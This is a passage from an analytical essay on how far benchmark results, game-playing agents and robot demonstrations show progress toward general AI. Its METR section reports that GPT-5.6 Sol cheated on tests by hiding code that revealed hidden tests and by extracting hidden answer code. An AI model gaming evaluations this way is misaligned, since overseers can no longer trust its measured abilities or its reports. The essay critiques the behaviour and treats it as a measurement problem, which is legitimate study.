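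Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. He blamed the assumption that thinking is a continuum, so that any success moves the whole field forward. In his view, tasks with a few exact rules, such as noughts and crosses, differ in kind from open-ended ones, such as using a language or betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. A program's success when people have listed all the relevant facts therefore doesn't show that it could cope when they can't.

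Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, wrote that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, and that nobody had shown any insurmountable obstacle further along it. Dreyfus rewrote their paragraph as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist who sees no reason he should not find the philosopher's stone. Nobody has proved the alchemist wrong, but that is no reason to think his method will work.

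In his 1972 book, Dreyfus called the mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step" and credited the phrase to Bar-Hillel. He later wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that "first step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in." Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the mistake to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is closer to the moon, and would be closer still in a taller tree. Similarly, a method's benchmark score can rise for years even if the method will never produce general intelligence.

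### Some first steps did lead somewhere

The best reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that language models did become much broader. Mitchell's examples of advances hailed as steps towards general AI were IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue only ever played chess, but GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, was followed by models that could write essays, summarise documents and pass the bar exam. Predicting the next word looks like a narrow task, and many critics had not expected it to lead to such a range of abilities.

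Second Thoughts admits that in recent years people have often confidently predicted that AI would not do something for a long time, only for AI to do it almost at once. Its author still expected AGI to take decades, partly because language models had succeeded only at tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, without background information or revision. That limit has also moved, since the best models now complete some of METR's software tasks that take people many hours.

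Dreyfus also concluded too much from a short run of results. In 1965 he argued that a chess program which leaves some moves unexamined will always lose some games to people, and he took a few years of slow progress in AI as a sign that "the boundary is near". Today's best chess programs leave most moves unexamined and still beat every human player. Extrapolating from slow progress is no safer than extrapolating from success. Elsewhere Dreyfus was more careful. He accepted that only experiments could show how much improved machines and programs would achieve, and a note in his 1972 book allows that a sufficiently complex neural network might be able to learn.

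Still, the success of language models doesn't justify step 4 as a general rule. People hailed Deep Blue and GPT-3 in much the same words, so no one could have used that praise to tell which of them would lead to broader abilities. A better clue at the time was that a single language model could do many different tasks without engineers rebuilding it for each one, which a general method should make possible and a chess program can't do.

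A sceptic can answer that the training text covered nearly every subject people write about, so the model may have learned thousands of narrow skills at once. This is the main point of disagreement about language models. It is hard to settle because showing transfer requires tasks unlike anything in the training data, and such tasks become harder to find as the training data grows.

### How much should one success count?

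A useful question is how much more likely the success would be if the system were general than if it were narrow, which is the likelihood ratio from the laundry robot example. This is more useful than treating a success as either proving general ability or not, as the four-step argument does. The chess argument went wrong because people assumed that a narrow machine had almost no chance of playing well, which made the ratio seem enormous. The ratio was actually close to 1, because a narrow machine could play very well.

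Suppose a general system has a probability of 0.6 of producing an impressive result on a certain test, and a narrow system has a probability of 0.1. An impressive result is then six times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one. If a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is general, the result raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

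This calculation is right if someone named the test in advance and would have reported the result either way. But suppose developers ran ten independent tests, and the reader learns only that at least one result was impressive. A general system would almost certainly produce at least one, since its chance of failing all ten is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 0.0001. A narrow system's chance of failing all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35, so it would produce at least one 65 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1/0.65, or 1.5, so the reader should raise the probability that the system is general from 20 per cent to only about 28 per cent.

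| What the reader learns | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one test named in advance impressed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 60% |
| At least one of ten tests impressed | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Exactly one of ten impressed | 0.0016 | 0.39 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Exactly three of ten impressed | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.74 | 16% |
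| Exactly four of ten impressed | 0.11 | 0.011 | 10 | 71% |

The same video of one success could come from any of these rows. If the reader learns that the other nine tests failed, the ten results together are strong evidence against generality. They count in favour only if at least four of the tests succeeded.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence from failures even more. With these numbers, a failure on a test named in advance should lower the reader's probability from 20 to 10 per cent. But a general system would have a more than 99 per cent chance of failing at least one of ten such tests. If a critic ran ten tests and reports only that the model failed one, the reader's probability should stay at almost exactly 20 per cent. Screenshots of a chatbot's silly mistakes are often evidence of this kind, because readers don't know how many questions the critic tried first.

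The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. If they were, ten successes out of ten would have a ratio of 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million. But if all ten tests require the same skill, as Second Thoughts' tennis tournaments do, the other nine successes add almost no evidence and the ratio stays close to 6. People will tend to count the successes as ten or as one depending on whether they want AGI to be near or far off.

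The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 are invented, and people disagree about them in real cases. The second, the probability that a narrow system would succeed, matters most. If it were 0.5, success on a test named in advance would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and would raise the reader's estimate from 20 to 23 per cent. Shortcuts, leaked questions and help from engineers weaken the evidence because they make a narrow system more likely to succeed.

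### One model and three scores

Naming a test in advance still leaves room for choice if the scoring rule is undecided. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the model on the tasks, about eight times each in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

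METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would have an 80% horizon a quarter as long, about 2.8 hours.

A horizon of 11.3 hours doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11.3 hours. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors lists this among the common misreadings of the measure and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A horizon for software tasks also doesn't carry over to other work. When METR compared fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it had to use an entirely different method for Tesla's self-driving data.

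GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

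| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

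Each rule has some merit. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense if the question is whether the model does what people ask, but it may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting them as successes breaks the link between task and ability in step 2, because a model that copies the answer doesn't need the skill the task was meant to test. Finding the hidden answer also takes skill, but it is evidence of a different ability.

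METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and the highest is well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different figures. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable use of prior knowledge, but it means the time horizon itself contributed little to the conclusion.

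Like cheating, the human baseline can change the result. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares the model's reliability with that of people, instead of using a fixed 50 per cent. The horizon in its title is more than 800,000 years. In the discussion, the author says that the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR timed.

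If someone had announced in May 2026 that a time horizon above 40 hours would impress him, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed his test under two of METR's three scoring rules and failed under the standard one. Unless he had also said how to score cheating, he could still have chosen which rule to apply after seeing the results.

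## What do agents in games and simulated worlds show?

AI researchers have used games since the 1950s, because a program can play a game thousands of times without breaking anything and the score is easy to read. Games are also useful for studying transfer, because a researcher can leave one game out of an agent's training and then test the agent on it. Between 2022 and 2026, agents became far better at games they had not encountered before. The size of the improvement depends on what the agents are compared with, and the companies that built them often chose the comparison.

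### Gato

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe converting text, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, the small numbered units that language models work with. They then trained the network to predict the next token in recordings of other systems at work. Gato learned 604 tasks this way, mostly by imitating specialist agents.

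Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter that "the game is over" and that scale was now what mattered. The paper's claims are more careful, though its introduction says that Gato can "outperform humans at playing Atari games". Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. Learning hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato better at Atari, and may have made it worse by using up its capacity. Reed and colleagues suggest a larger network would do better, and say they kept Gato small so it could control a robot in real time.

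The team kept four tasks out of Gato's training: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated robot assembly task, foraging for apples in a 3D world, and Atari boxing. Gato could not learn these from a demonstration in its prompt, because its memory was too short to hold enough of one. So the team trained a smaller version of the network further on demonstrations of each task, and compared it with networks that had narrower earlier training or none. Broad training helped with the pole and the assembly task. For the apples, earlier training on similar 3D tasks was enough. In boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any that had trained on other tasks first.

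Gato's results with a robot arm were better evidence of transfer. All of its training data on stacking showed a red block going onto a blue one. The team then trained it further on some simulated demonstrations of stacking blue on green and 500 human ones, which took under three hours to collect. Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, while a network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded in 0.5 per cent. The earlier training helped a lot, but the new task was only a small change from a familiar one.

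Later in 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from learning its tasks together. De Freitas's remark was about where scaling would lead, so results on four held-out tasks could neither confirm nor refute it. They do show that in 2022 Gato, though described as a generalist, needed fresh training for each new task.

### SIMA 2

By 2025 the laboratory, now Google DeepMind, could build agents on top of a language model that already contained much knowledge about the world. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games as a person does, using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The team trained a small version of Google's model Gemini on recordings of people playing, then by trial and error. In the ten game worlds it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came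 close to experienced human players. Those players had to meet the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them.

The team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, both of which it had kept out of the gameplay training. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories, and SIMA 1 in only two. Minecraft was not entirely new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned about it from other data. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is the cleaner test, and SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 there too, by more than 10 percentage points.

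The SIMA Team also tested people who had played video games but neither ASKA nor Minecraft. They succeeded at about 32 per cent of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19 per cent in Minecraft. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to such games. But it counted only people's first attempts, because players had learned how the game worked after two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. The comparison therefore leaves out fast learning, which is a large part of what people mean by general ability. The team also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from it, since people mostly failed by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

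SIMA 2 could also improve with practice, but only through further training on its own attempts. After several rounds of this training, it went from completing fewer than a quarter of one set of ASKA tasks to completing all of them, according to a Gemini model that graded the videos. The grader might share the agent's blind spots, since both come from the same model family, although the team had adjusted the grading to agree with human preferences.

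The paper's claims about robots go further than its experiments. The team writes in the abstract that the work "validates a path" towards agents for virtual and eventually physical worlds, but it did not test SIMA 2 on a robot. In the closest test, the agent navigated photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model. The team also lists precise movement and reliable visual understanding of 3D scenes as unsolved, and a robot would need both.

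The SIMA Team's wording about general intelligence is also generous. After training on games, SIMA 2 scored about 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 20 per cent lower on science questions. The team calls this a "minor regression" and concludes that skill in virtual worlds "need not come at the expense of general intelligence". A sceptic could conclude from the same scores that the training had reduced general intelligence by up to a fifth.

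One of the team's control experiments is better evidence about transfer than either description. Without any training on gameplay, the larger model Gemini Pro, which could answer hard science questions, succeeded at only 7 per cent of the tasks in the ten training worlds. The team concludes that the ability to act in such worlds does not emerge from current training on language and images, and that developers have to train for it.

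### The games of ARC-AGI-3

Unlike DeepMind, which tested its own agents, the ARC Prize Foundation tests agents built by others. The AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the non-profit in 2024. It accepts donations from AI companies but says they have no influence over its results. Melanie Mitchell, who described the four fallacies discussed in the previous section, sits on the panel that reviews its methods.

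In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a benchmark of 135 small games. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the games are meant to measure how quickly a player learns. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions, and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could draw only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

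ARC Prize scores an agent on how few actions it needs. The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from inflating the average. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

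These rules can make a fairly capable agent look hopeless, because few people who see a low score would guess that the agent had completed most of the levels. Suppose an agent clears the first three of five levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions each time, and then gets stuck. Those levels carry 6 of the 15 units of weight, and the agent earns a quarter of that, so it scores 10 per cent for the game.

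The human baseline is also easy to misread. The paper says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the performance of the middle player among only those who finished it, for example the third-best of four or five. A typical tester would therefore score well below 100 per cent, and OpenAI later estimated the average on the public games at 48 per cent.

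Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the leading models at launch, scored 0.5 per cent. Even if people average 48 per cent, that is a huge gap. But the foundation was looking for such a gap, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the benchmark is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test designed this way can reveal a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are.

### Why were the early scores so low?

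ARC Prize first blamed the models for their low scores. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and records of reasoning from two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. It found that the models noticed what single actions did but could not build these observations into an understanding of the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth action that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never used the two together to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 had the right idea in some games but kept going back to other theories, such as that it was playing Tetris or Pong.

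On 29 July 2026, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI offered a different explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent, which puzzled them because the same model had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. They found two causes in the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also began dropping the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

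Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither setting gives the model any hint about the games. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

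OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was disappointing, much as people in Ditto and Lopez's saliva test waited longer when the strip showed a bad result. But the fault was real, and outsiders could check it because ARC Prize publishes its testing code and OpenAI's settings are available to any developer.

The discovery makes part of ARC Prize's diagnosis less certain, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move could well keep returning to theories it had already considered. Forgetting explains other failures less well. For example, Opus 4.7 once cleared a level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the same misunderstanding into the next level and never recovered.

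ARC Prize already knew that a harness could greatly change a model's score. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one that let a model use code to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, and that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disputes the first conclusion and argues that perception, more than planning, determines the results. People see a picture of the game, while the models in OpenAI's experiment received each frame as text.

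### Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later come to see the model as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

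ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" means there was little private reasoning to retain, compaction may account for most of the gain in that row. Oddly, Astra did worse with low effort than with none in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so some of this may be chance.

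OpenAI reports the best score from any effort level. With the Provider Adapter, this makes Astra look only slightly better, because all six scores are between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. It would matter much more with the Standard harness, where the best score is over three times the worst.

The comparison with other models is a bigger problem. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that because the conditions differed, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the two scores is due to the model. TNW admits that it had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

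In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. That is still a large improvement, but the gap is 55 points instead of 92. The other fair comparison would be to run both models in OpenAI's harness. Sol's score of 38.3 per cent is close to what that comparison needs, but it comes from the public games, whose relative difficulty is unclear. The March paper describes them as easier than the private games, while ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that they are harder than the semi-private ones.

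OpenAI's table also conflicts with the company's own argument. In July, OpenAI explained why the Standard harness underrated Sol, but five weeks later it used the score from that harness to measure how far Astra had advanced. Claude Opus 5 may have been underrated in the same way, since TNW reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

### Which harness gives the fairer test?

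OpenAI argues that testers should run a model the way people use it. The company trained its models to think privately and to keep those thoughts, so a harness that deletes them after every move tests the models in a setup that OpenAI doesn't recommend to anyone. The two settings are also general. OpenAI uses them for programming and office work, whereas researchers built the Duke harness around three of the games.

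The weakness of this argument is that each company can choose its own conditions. Readers then can't tell a better model from better software around it, and a company can keep trying settings until it likes the score. People also use models in more than one way. OpenAI notes that it runs its evaluations in its research environment or through its programming interface, but that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers.

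ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface lets it compare models from different companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through such an interface. The Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. No company can gain an advantage by choosing its own memory software.

But the same conditions can be harder on one model than another. A model trained to rely on stored reasoning will lose more than one that writes thorough notes. The comparison with people is not quite fair either. ARC Prize's policy is to try to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. The human testers had no notepad, but they also didn't forget their reasoning between moves.

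The ARC Prize Foundation's own prediction in March supports OpenAI on one point. It expected the best ideas from harness research, if general enough, to become part of the models that companies sell. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting models to reason step by step and led to OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning and compaction also seem to have moved from harnesses into commercial models, so it would be wrong to dismiss the 99.9 per cent as the work of clever engineers who knew the games.

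The Standard harness is therefore better for ranking models, and the Provider Adapter is better for finding out what a complete system can do. Live Science objects that the adapter is closed to rival developers. According to TNW, it uses documented features that any developer can call. A rival can't run its own model behind OpenAI's software, but ARC Prize's definition of the adapter allows for memory features that other companies design. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with clear labels. That makes it harder to pick the score one prefers without anyone noticing, but it doesn't settle whether ranking models or measuring complete systems matters more for AGI.

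### The launch figures that changed

The ARC-AGI-3 score was not the only figure that needed a footnote. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, an article for Fortune, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. Several numbers had changed during the afternoon of 3 September, and some changed again by the next day:

| Figure | First copy | Later that afternoon | 4 September |
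|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hard mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hard mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because test conditions often shift in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They said companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores, a practice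 known as "benchmaxxing", and complained that OpenAI had published almost no details of its hallucination test.

Some of the edits made Astra look better for a few hours. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's rival model, dropped almost ten points in mathematics, more than the few points of noise OpenAI described. Other edits made Astra look worse. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark, and doubling Sol's score on software exploits made Astra's advance look smaller. OpenAI said it might reverse that last change because the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Its post now gives 5.5 per cent for Sol again, and 87.8 per cent for Fable 5.1 in mathematics.

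A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6 per cent, but the published post gave a figure above 99.9. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 per cent for maximum effort and 99.9 for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the score for one setting with the best score for any setting.

This record could have come from hurried staff correcting mistakes, or from staff who wanted Astra to win and looked hardest at the numbers that disappointed them. Telling which would require knowing who asked for each change and why. Chen would like companies to state what has changed in a test whenever they revise a score, which would answer part of the question.

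### What a near-perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI. It says it made clear when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". A warning given in advance deserves more weight than one given only after a machine has passed. But the foundation also said in March that its leaderboard was meant to help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. If a score below 1 per cent was a sign of distance, a score near 100 has to count as some sign of progress. ARC Prize accepts this and calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation.

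These positions are consistent if the games are a necessary but not sufficient test of human-like learning ability. A system with that ability should almost always pass, but a system without it might pass too, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The July discovery complicates this by showing that a low score could come partly from the harness. People who cited the March scores as proof that AGI was far off trusted a headline figure as readily as people who cite 99.9 per cent as proof that it has arrived.

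Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people do. ARC Prize later reported that this was wrong. Astra, run in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

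That is a striking result on the measure the foundation had chosen to capture human-like learning. But the measure counts only moves in the game, so a player can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

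Astra may also have practised on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the test games private and made them different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate many lookalikes and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. There is no comparable evidence that Astra practised this way, but neither harness could have detected it.

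The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out many difficulties found in other games. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, there is always a way to win, and most people who win do so within minutes. Players can also take their time over each move. In Valheim, one of the games that SIMA 2 trained on, a player hunting deer has to approach from downwind and has a split second to react if the deer bolts. SIMA 2 still struggled with tasks like this after practice, but an agent can score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without having to react quickly.

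## What does progress in robotics show?

Robots have to deal with much of what the ARC-AGI-3 games leave out. A towel lands in a different shape each time it is dropped, and a robot has little time to react when a mug starts to slip. But success at physical work is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks, and failure is weaker evidence against it.

When a person folds a shirt neatly, we assume that they could also fold a towel, fold clothes in a friend's bedroom and pick up a dropped sock. We are almost always right, because people who can do one of these things can do the others. But a robot that folds a shirt may have learned only to fold shirts of about that size on a similar table. Viewers who judge it as they would judge a person credit it with abilities that nobody has tested.

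Mitchell's point that walking only feels easy is an example of Moravec's paradox, which says that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could already play draughts like adults but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He argued that this was because perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had had very little time to evolve. If he was right, we can't infer much about when a robot will load a dishwasher from an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, or much about how well AI can reason from a robot that drops the plates. The second point weakens LeCun's reply to Musk.

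### Claims of generality

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced a family of models built on the language model Gemini 2.0, as a step towards "general-purpose autonomous AI in the physical world". One of them is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The paper argues that such a robot needs human-level "embodied reasoning", meaning a grasp of space, physics and cause and effect. The team created a benchmark, ERQA, and used it to test Gemini 2.0's embodied reasoning.

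Later that year, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) described a new reasoning model as a "generalist" that kept the generality of a leading language model. The team measured this generality on three benchmarks, which cover university-level questions about images, difficult science questions and programming exercises. None of them requires a model to move anything. The scores help show whether training for robotics has damaged the model's other skills, as training on games did to SIMA 2's. They don't show that a robot can do many kinds of work, though a reader could easily take "generalist" to mean that in a robotics paper.

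*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls a robot with arms on a moving base. The researchers report that the robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. They say no system that learns the whole task from data had done this before, and they credit training on a mixture of sources, including other robots and the web.

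A robot that works in an unfamiliar home shows real transfer, which is better evidence than any quiz about images. But Black and colleagues claim transfer to new rooms and objects, not to new kinds of work. A robot that could tidy any kitchen would be very useful but still narrow. Black and colleagues also say it is an open question how far models of this type can generalise outside the laboratory. Both companies tested their own models, which raises the question of how much can go wrong when a robot's builders also demonstrate it.

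### What a video leaves out

A robot that succeeds three times in ten has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If its makers publish only that success, the footage is genuine but misleads viewers about how reliable the robot is. Speeding up the video misleads them further. At four times normal speed, a two-minute struggle with a sock lasts half a minute, and viewers miss the hesitation that would have revealed the robot's uncertainty.

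The robot may also have had help from a remote operator or an easy setting. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, is the best-known critic of humanoid robots. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that someone operates the robot remotely whenever they demonstrate this in person. In the summer of 2026 he added, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around.

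He does not list the demonstrations he has in mind, so a claim about all of them is hard to check. Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes are a partial counterexample, although the robot was not a walking humanoid.

The choice of task can mislead even if the robot works alone, at normal speed and in a stranger's house. In a passage in Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), his colleague Benjie Holson explains why folding laundry suits current methods. Engineers typically record a person steering a robot through the same short activity hundreds of times, then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The person can't feel much through the robot and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the trained robot is accurate to within one to three centimetres. These limitations matter little for towels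 and T-shirts, because they need little force, a simple pinch will hold them, and a camera can show whether the grip is good.

The engineer with the laundry-folding robot may thus have picked, in good faith, one of the household jobs that tell us least about how well a robot could do the others. Holson proposes jobs that are harder for robots but that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

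### Nine successes in ten

Suppose a company avoids all these faults, runs ten trials and reports every one. The robot succeeds in nine. The obvious conclusion is that it works 90 per cent of the time, but ten trials are too few to show this. A common way of working out the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. With more trials and the same observed rate, the interval narrows slowly:

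| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 successes in 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 successes in 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Robots at the two ends of the first interval would perform very differently. If a job has five such steps and each succeeds or fails independently, a robot with a 98 per cent success rate on each step finishes the job 90 per cent of the time, while one with a 60 per cent rate finishes it 8 per cent of the time.

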